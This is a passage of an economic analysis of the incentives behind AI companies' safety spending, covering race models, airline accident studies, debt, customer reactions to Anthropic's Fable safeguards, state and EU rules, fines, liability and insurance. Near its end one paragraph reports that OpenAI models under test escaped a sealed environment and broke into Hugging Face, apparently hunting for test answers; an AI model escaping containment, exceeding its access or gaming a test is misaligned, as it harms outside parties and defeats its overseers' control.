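How much risk teams take depends on what they know about each other. If each knows only its own capability, the weak ones take more risks to catch up. If every team knows all the others' capabilities, the leader only has to stay ahead of the second team, so it chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e. The narrower its lead, the less safety it chooses. The table applies the formulas to a race in which μ is 2.

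| Chance of disaster | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Each team knows its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Every team knows all of them | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

More rivals can lower the danger when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because the winner of a larger race is then less likely to be a weak team taking big risks. With μ at 4 and e at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%.

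Profits enter this model through e. If the winner will earn enormous margins, losing hurts more and every team takes more risks. A team's budget has no effect, because safety in the model takes only time, not money. The model is therefore a reasonable guide to decisions about delay, but a poor guide to decisions about a filter that adds 1% to serving costs and doesn't slow research.

The model's percentages are not forecasts. Real AI companies can fall behind for months and still keep most of their customers, which should make them more careful than the teams in the model. But each of those teams loses everything it values in a disaster, while a real company might bear only a small part of the harm it caused.

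The result about information complicates the case for AI companies publishing more. Evidence that one company is pulling ahead, such as METR's finding on the speed of Anthropic's progress, could push the others to take more risks. But the model covers only knowledge of capability. Outside evaluators could also tell each company what precautions its rivals take, and a company that knows its rivals are waiting has less reason to rush. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that trust and agreements between teams could reduce the danger.

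### Airline profits and accidents

Airlines make safety decisions under competition and sometimes severe financial pressure, and their accidents are hard to hide. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, used records of 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986 to test whether less profitable airlines had more accidents.

Rose compared each airline's accident rate with its operating margin in the previous year, so that the cost of an accident could not explain the low profit. She allowed for flight length, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the harsh conditions in Alaska. She also allowed for changes that affected all airlines in a given year, such as better technology.

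A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in Rose's data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. For an airline with the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error more than half its size. But the link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with its own record in other years, which counts against the explanation that some airlines have good managers who achieve both profits and safety.

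The effect was largest among the smaller airlines in her sample. For them, the same rise in margin went with 16% to 21% fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear effect. The accident data alone could not rule out the same effect at airlines of all sizes, but the difference was clear in reports of less serious incidents, which are much more common. A one-point rise in margin went with 4% to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines and slightly more at large ones. Incident reports are less reliable, though, because a careful airline may report more of its mistakes.

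A later study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, however, found that they were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. According to BYU News, the study, by the Brigham Young University researcher Madsen, found that each 10% gap between an airline's performance and its profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. One possible explanation is that managers close to a target trim safety spending to reach it, though Madsen doubts that they do so consciously. If he is right, a newly listed company such as Anthropic, with investors watching every quarter, might be most tempted to economise when it is just short of their expectations.

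The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also objects that fatal airline accidents in America fell from an average of 6.3 a year to 3.8 after deregulation in 1978, although many people had feared that airlines would neglect safety. This is weak evidence against Rose, because flying was becoming safer anyway and she allowed for that trend when she compared airlines. She also said that her results were not an argument for or against deregulation.

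Rose's findings apply only partly to AI. She suggests that the largest airlines may have had less freedom to cut safety because federal inspectors watched them more closely. If so, size alone would not stop a large AI company without such inspectors from cutting safety. A strong regulator may have mattered for the same reason in Hausman's nuclear results. The effect Rose found is also modest. By her average estimate, a fall of four percentage points in an airline's margin, about as much as Anthropic's adjusted margin fell in the third quarter, would be associated with 4% more accidents.

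### Why debt can reward a gamble

One possible explanation for Rose's result is that owners of a nearly bankrupt company have little left to lose. Michael Jensen and William Meckling set out the general argument in 1976. Lenders can receive no more than they are owed, so owners keep everything above that amount. If the company fails, owners lose only what they put in, and lenders bear the remaining losses.

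Suppose an AI company owes $100m. If it tests its new model before release, the company will be worth $110m. If it releases the model immediately, it has an even chance of being worth $180m or $20m, an average of $100m. Testing is therefore better for the owners and lenders together. But after the debt is repaid as far as possible, the owners would have $10m with testing and an average of $40m without it, so they do better by releasing immediately.

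| $ million | Test first | Release immediately (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | 110 | 100 |
| Lenders receive | 100 | 60 |
| Owners receive | 10 | 40 |
| Owners receive if the company also has $200m in cash | 210 | 200 |

With $200m in the bank, the company can repay its lenders whatever happens. The owners then bear the whole loss from a bad release, so they prefer to test.

Long leases and minimum payments can have the same effect as debt, with suppliers in the position of lenders. Anthropic had $900.9bn of commitments, but its cash and the proceeds of its share offering came to about three times what it owed for the following year, and Mowshowitz notes that its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive by $3.9bn. Its owners would have lost a great deal if a reckless release had ruined the company. Owners would be more tempted to gamble at a company with little cash and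 large losses, or at Anthropic if its growth stopped and it still had to pay the bills for later years.

Debt can also make managers more careful. Lenders may demand limits on risk, and executives may fear bankruptcy more than shareholders do, since they can't spread their careers across many companies.

Jensen and Meckling's argument applies most strongly when the people in charge profit from gambling with lenders' money. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a Long-Term Benefit Trust generally has the power to elect a majority of the board, and its trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. A special share gives the founders 50.1% of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, but no right to profits. These arrangements weaken the motive to gamble, though the founders' other holdings could still give them one.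 Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic indefinitely and notes that they and the employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not for AI safety.

Even a company with plenty of cash and no debt can have a motive to gamble with the safety of outsiders. If a disaster would cost more than the company is worth, its victims bear the excess, just as lenders bear the losses when a borrower can't repay them.

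### Do customers pay for safety?

Anthropic sells mostly to businesses, which have more power than individual users to demand safeguards or refuse them. Rijo reported that more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, and about 250 brought in more than $10m. Amodei argues that AI companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. But Anthropic warned in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, EconoTimes reported.

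Some people suspect that Anthropic's warnings are mainly advertising, and Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* is sympathetic to this view. Anthropic said its Mythos Preview model was too dangerous to release publicly, then two months later released Fable, a version of Mythos with safeguards. A company could have honest reasons for this, since safety advocates usually ask companies to restrict a model while building better safeguards. But by announcing the danger, Anthropic also told customers that it had an exceptionally powerful product.

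Anthropic's growth is weak evidence that customers will pay for safety. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April, according to data from the business payments company Ramp. Customers may have chosen Anthropic for its reputation for safety or simply because they preferred its models. The buyers' complaints in the article were about price, and one chief executive called the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential".

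Anthropic lost at least one large customer over its limits on use. It refused to let the US military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in February 2026 President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using them. The Department of War then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or abandon purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts. Anthropic's revenue still grew by 144% in the second quarter, though nobody knows how much it would have grown without the dispute.

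### The dispute over Fable's data

The clearest evidence of how business customers react to a safeguard comes from Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Many businesses had contracts under which Anthropic kept none of their data. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic overrode those agreements and required 30 days' data retention for all use of the new model.

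Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains why the company needs to keep records of exchanges long enough to compare them. An attacker can split a cyberattack into many harmless-looking tasks, spread across several sessions and accounts, and a filter that checks each exchange and then deletes it will miss the pattern. Anthropic said that customers generally understood this, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found the policy difficult to accept. A bank or law firm, for example, may have strict rules on who can see its clients' information.

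Anthropic made matters worse by initially hiding when it applied some of Fable's safeguards, which angered AI researchers, Fortune (2026) reported five days before its article on the government order. The unsigned website Mentat (2026) says that some researchers received a weaker model at full price without being told, and that Anthropic apologised and reversed the practice within a week. It also says that Microsoft restricted its own employees' use of Fable. If a stronger source confirmed this, it would be a striking example of a buyer leaving over safeguards.

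With Fable 5.1, Anthropic announced a replacement data retention policy that it had designed with more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep the data on their own servers. They can store the records in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems still search the records for signs of serious misuse, but can send warnings to the customer's staff instead of Anthropic's. The Stack noted that OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so a company that kept the stricter terms would have risked losing customers to its rival.

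Spence's reasoning fits this episode well. The banks were valuable customers close to leaving, so their preferences shaped the safeguard. They also had a reason to want monitoring, because it can reveal a stolen employee login. The new design probably serves that purpose as well as the old one. It offers less protection against misuse by the customer's own staff, since the customer may receive the warning and decide what to do about it.

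Anthropic also offered eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and 5.1 until the new system was ready. Anthropic says that checking exchanges one at a time was not enough to catch the most sophisticated misuse, so it temporarily accepted weaker protection to keep those customers. The risk may have been small if the eligible companies were well known and had good security.

Nobody has published how much the original policy contributed to Anthropic's weaker third quarter. The episode does not show that customers will pay more for safety, because Anthropic charges nothing for the new system. Customers who store their own records pay their cloud company for the space, but they mainly gain privacy.

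### Predicted effects on safety work

The table gives predictions for a company that cares only about profit, with one feature changed at a time. "More" means the feature gives the company a reason to do more of that kind of safety work. Red-teaming depends mostly on people's time, so a shortage of chips affects it less than it affects evaluations. None of the evidence comes from a systematic comparison of AI companies.

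| Feature | Evaluations | Red-teaming | Safeguards | Delay | Evidence on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High gross margin | More | More | More | Less | None; the accounts show only that safety is affordable |
| Large revenue | More | More | Little change | Little change | None |
| Models replaced every few months | More often, with less time for each | More often, with less time for each | Little change | Less | None |
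| Chips fully used | Less | Little change | Less | Slightly more | Some for evaluations and research: OpenAI reportedly refused its safety team chips |
| Chips paid for but idle | More | Little change | More | Less | None |
| Expensive interruptions | More | More | More | Less | Some, from nuclear plants |
| Close rivals | Less | Less | Less | Less | Mixed: Anthropic wants rivals to slow down too, but delayed some work alone |
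| Low profits | Less | Less | Less | Less | Some, from airlines, but Madsen's results conflict with Rose's |
| Heavy debt and little cash | Less | Less | Less | Less | None specific to debt; Rose's results are consistent with it |
| Large customers who can easily leave | More, if customers ask for results | More, if customers ask for results | More if they protect the customer, less if they are a burden | Less | Some for safeguards, from Fable's data policy |

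## Audits, liability and insurance

Neither customers nor investors have much reason to pay for precautions that mainly protect strangers. Governments can require a company to take those precautions or make it pay for the harm it causes.

### The rules and whom they cover

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. All three require the largest developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they will assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The Illinois law also requires them to publish a summary of their risk assessments whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

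Only Illinois requires an audit. From 2028, a developer with revenue above $500m in the preceding year must hire an independent auditor every year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's RAISE Act uses the same revenue threshold but does not require an audit. The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has obeyed the law and assesses its internal controls. This is narrower than judging whether a model is safe, since a company could follow a weak safety framework perfectly.

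The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must document their models, and those with the most capable models must also test them, reduce serious risks and report incidents.

The US federal government relies on voluntary schemes. Newsday reported that an executive order lets it examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. In September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). By 31 December, each must hire an outside auditor and set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. A company that misses the date faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). Open Magazine's *Super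 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding.

| Rule | Main type of cost | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Fixed, per year and per model | $1m per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Fixed, per year and per model | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois law | Fixed, per year and per model, plus an annual audit | $1m, then $3m |
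| EU duties for general-purpose models | Fixed per model, plus a cost per request if the developer uses filters | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
| Federal review before release | Delay | None |
| White House accord | Fixed, per year | None |

### What compliance might cost

No Illinois audit has taken place yet, so any price is a guess. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that complying with its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a system worth €170,000, and that checking the system would add €3,000 to €7,500. This estimate offers only some guidance, because it covers small applications and predates the duties for general-purpose models.

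American rules on financial controls may be a closer parallel, because they also require companies to show that their internal checks work. In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission estimated that companies would spend an average of about $91,000 a year assessing their controls. A 2009 survey by its staff found an average cost of more than $2m. The 2003 estimate excluded the outside auditor's fee, which explains part of the gap.

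An AI audit could well cost more, since few people are qualified to do one. The table below assumes an audit costs $5m a year. It compares that with the cost of a filter that adds 5% to serving costs, and the cost of waiting 30 days, once a year, for a model that would add 20% to revenue. All costs are shares of annual revenue.

| Rule | Developer with $500m of revenue and a 33% margin | Anthropic at its third-quarter rate and 85% margin |
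|---|---|---|
| Annual audit | 1.0% | 0.007% |
| Filter on every request | 3.4% | 0.75% |
| 30-day wait, company cancels the chips | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| 30-day wait, chips stand idle at the company's expense | 1.6% | 1.6% |

The audit is more than 100 times as heavy a burden for the smaller company as for Anthropic. The wait is the only rule that can cost Anthropic a larger share of its revenue than it costs the smaller company, and only if both companies can cancel their chips.

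The state laws let a developer choose its own precautions, without requiring any particular filter, but it must then follow the framework it has published. It can therefore make compliance cheaper by promising less. In Illinois it cannot do this secretly, because it must publish any material change to the framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, a draft of the federal order proposed a 90-day review, and President Trump delayed signing it after industry pushback. The final order cut the period to 30 days. For a model that would add 20% to Anthropic's revenue, a 90-day wait would cost about $2.8bn and a 30-day wait $0.94bn. A compulsory 90-day wait for American companies alone would also use up nearly half of the six- to seven-month lead that the best closed models have over open-weight ones in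 cybersecurity. But a review that runs alongside the company's own final tests might add less than 30 days, or no delay at all.

### Do fixed costs protect large companies?

Economists have long worried that regulation helps big companies by burdening their smaller rivals. A $5m audit would take a quarter of the revenue of a start-up that earns $20m. Large developers might even welcome a rule requiring such audits.

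The usual reply is that revenue thresholds exempt small companies, which is largely convincing for the Illinois audit. Even a company at the $500m threshold would spend only 1% of its revenue on the assumed audit. That is also small compared with the cost of competing at the frontier, where a single training run can cost $500m.

The reply is weaker in Europe, where the threshold for the strictest duties is based mainly on training computation. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. That many operations would take an H100 about 7 million hours at 40% of its full speed and cost roughly $19m at October's rental price. A company with hardly any revenue could therefore face the same testing duties as Google.

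Revenue thresholds have the opposite weakness, because a company can build a dangerous model before it earns much. Anthropic's revenue in 2024 was about $390m, so a law like Illinois's would have exempted it from audits throughout 2025, even though it was already a leading developer and its revenue grew more than tenfold that year.

### Penalties and revenue

New York's maximum penalty of $1m for a first violation equals about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and the $3m maximum for later violations equals less than half an hour. For a company with annual revenue of $500m, $1m is about 18 hours of revenue. DLA Piper (2026) notes that California and Illinois also allow penalties of up to $1m for a first violation.

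A company that cares only about profit obeys a rule if

chance of being caught × (penalty + other losses) > cost of obeying.

If the Illinois audit cost $5m and the state treated a missed audit as one violation, such a company would save money by skipping the audit every year and paying the fine. Fines alone would also do little to enforce a promise that is expensive to keep. A company that had committed in its framework to hold back a risky model could earn $0.94bn by releasing it 30 days early, more than the maximum fines for 300 repeat violations combined.

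The company could still obey the law to avoid other losses, such as those from customers' reaction to a public finding that it had broken the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the Illinois law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith. The small fines are probably adequate for duties that cost little to meet, such as reporting an incident.

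Enforcement depends heavily on state attorneys general. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, neither the Illinois nor the New York law lets private citizens sue under it. California lets employees sue if their employer punishes them for whistleblowing. Audits therefore matter partly because they raise the chance that someone will discover a violation.

Under the EU's AI Act, maximum fines rise with a company's worldwide turnover. The highest limit is 7%, but the limit for developers of general-purpose models is 3%. The calculation uses the previous year's turnover, so Anthropic's maximum fine in 2026 was about $140m, or 18 hours of its third-quarter revenue. If its 2026 revenue reaches $50bn, the maximum for 2027 will be about $1.5bn. A fine of that size would outweigh the gain from releasing that risky model a month early if the company expected to be caught and fined the full amount.

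### The judgment-proof problem

If companies must pay for the harm they cause, regulators don't have to specify every precaution in advance. But a company cannot pay out more than it has, so it has no financial reason to prevent the part of a loss that exceeds its assets. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

Suppose a precaution costs K and lowers the chance of a disaster by d. The disaster would do harm H, and the company has assets A. Society benefits from the precaution if

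d × H > K,

but a company that looks only at its own losses will pay for it only if

d × (the smaller of A and H) > K.

If a $40m programme lowers the chance of a $100bn disaster by a tenth of a percentage point, it prevents $100m of expected harm. A company with $20bn of assets can lose no more than that, so the programme would save it only $20m and it would not buy it. The company would need at least $40bn of assets for the programme to pay for itself. Shavell added that such a company also has less reason to buy insurance, since part of the premium would cover harm that it could otherwise leave to its victims.

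Small developers are the most likely to have this problem, and revenue thresholds also exempt them from audits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) considered whether frontier companies could pay $20bn, roughly the most that commercial insurers might cover for one company. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, thought that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could and that many start-ups could not, but was unsure about Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's cash, credit line and share offering proceeds now come to about $240bn, 12 times the $20bn in Trout's test.

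Physical assets can help a heavy industrial company pay for an accident. BP has paid about $65bn for the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, partly by selling oilfields and other property. But a plant may be hard to sell quickly, and lenders may have first claim on it. The Californian utility PG&E filed for bankruptcy in 2019, facing an estimated $30bn of wildfire claims, even though it owned a vast network of power lines.

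Anthropic is in a better position than many industrial companies to cover a loss of tens of billions, because cash is easier to pay out than money tied up in a steelworks. A high market value is less reliable than cash because it reflects the profits investors expect. A disaster caused by the company's own model could destroy those expectations just when it needed to sell shares. Trout also notes that much of an AI start-up's value lies in algorithms, reputation and staff, which creditors may find hard to sell or keep.

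Long contracts for chips weaken Anthropic's ability to compensate disaster victims. Suppose a disaster ended its sales and left it bankrupt with $240bn in cash. Suppose also that it owed victims $100bn, and still owed suppliers $300bn after the suppliers had found other users for some of the chips. If all these claims ranked equally, the victims would receive 60 cents on the dollar. A software company with the same cash and no such contracts could pay the victims in full.

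A company with plenty of money may still avoid paying for harm it causes. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to a business customer to the fees that customer paid over the previous 12 months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Those terms don't bind people or companies that have no contract with OpenAI, but they may have to go to court to get compensation. In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested escaped a sealed environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test's answers. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100m of computing for community defences. CSIS reports that OpenAI had not agreed.

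Trout concludes that inability to pay is not the main reason frontier companies take too little care. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20bn in cash for accidents. He gives more weight to competition for customers and to the fact that safety research helps rivals as much as the company that pays for it. His argument is strongest for losses that a rich company could afford, and a $1tn disaster would cost several times more than even Anthropic has in cash.

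### Insurers pull back

Insurance could make up some of the shortfall. Insurers could also encourage care by charging safer companies less, as many do for buildings with good fire protection. LawAI explains that a fire-resistant house also protects its neighbours, so a company that insures the whole street gains more from the improvement than the homeowner does. Similarly, an insurer of several AI developers could pay once for safety research that reduced accidents at all of them.

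So far, insurers have mostly tried to limit their exposure. CSIS describes a standard exclusion for generative AI that became available for American business liability policies in January 2026. More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions during the year, and by April state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. Insurers might not use the exclusions even when they are approved. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so.

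Insurers have trouble setting a price because AI losses vary so widely. CSIS's examples range from C$812 for bad advice from an Air Canada chatbot to Anthropic's $1.5bn copyright settlement. Insurers also cannot easily see how a customer uses AI. They most fear that a fault in one popular model could cause thousands of claims at once. Fire insurance, by contrast, works because normally only a few policyholders have a fire in the same year.

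Some specialist insurers sell cover for AI failures, but CSIS puts their limits at $25m to $50m per customer. OpenAI reportedly had up to $300m of cover in 2025, although Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) noted disagreement about the amount. Both OpenAI and Anthropic considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its copyright settlement.

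According to Nolan, Anthropic warns investors that any single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that insurers may also lack the expertise. Anthropic would therefore have to pay for a catastrophe largely from its own assets.

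More insurance would not necessarily make companies more careful. A company with full cover and an inattentive insurer has less reason to prevent accidents than one with no cover. CSIS cites research by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, set shallow security requirements and often paid criminals' ransom demands.

### Nuclear power's compulsory pool

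Private insurers were also unwilling to take on the full risk of American nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 set up a system that now has two main layers. A plant's owner must buy about $500m of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all American reactors must contribute up to about $166m per reactor. With around 95 reactors, this makes roughly $16bn available, and the law limits the industry's liability to that amount.

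Every owner may have to pay for an accident at someone else's plant, so each has a reason to care how the others behave. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the companies founded an organisation to inspect one another's plants, though they also had the industry's reputation to protect. The limit on liability weakens their incentive to prevent accidents, because an accident can cost far more than they would have to pay. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5tn, then almost $190bn, or about 12 times the American pool.

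The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, modelled on the nuclear industry's. Trout favours a narrow requirement that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably through an insurer that the developers own jointly. He would not let a company meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. Trout's employer could profit from such a market, but his proposal does address the problem that ordinary insurers are leaving this risk uncovered.

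CSIS warns that the nuclear liability system would need major changes to work for AI. Reactors are few, their locations are known and they have one regulator, whereas thousands of businesses may use the same AI model. It proposes that Congress prepare a federal scheme to cover the largest losses, with the industry paying for the layer below.

A pool of frontier companies would also have far fewer members. If the six companies that signed the White House accord shared the cost of a $100bn disaster equally, each would owe about $17bn, a quarter of Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate. Victims would be more likely to receive full compensation, but a company rich enough to pay the whole $100bn would bear only a sixth of the cost of its own mistake. To keep its members careful, the pool would have to inspect them and charge the riskier ones more.
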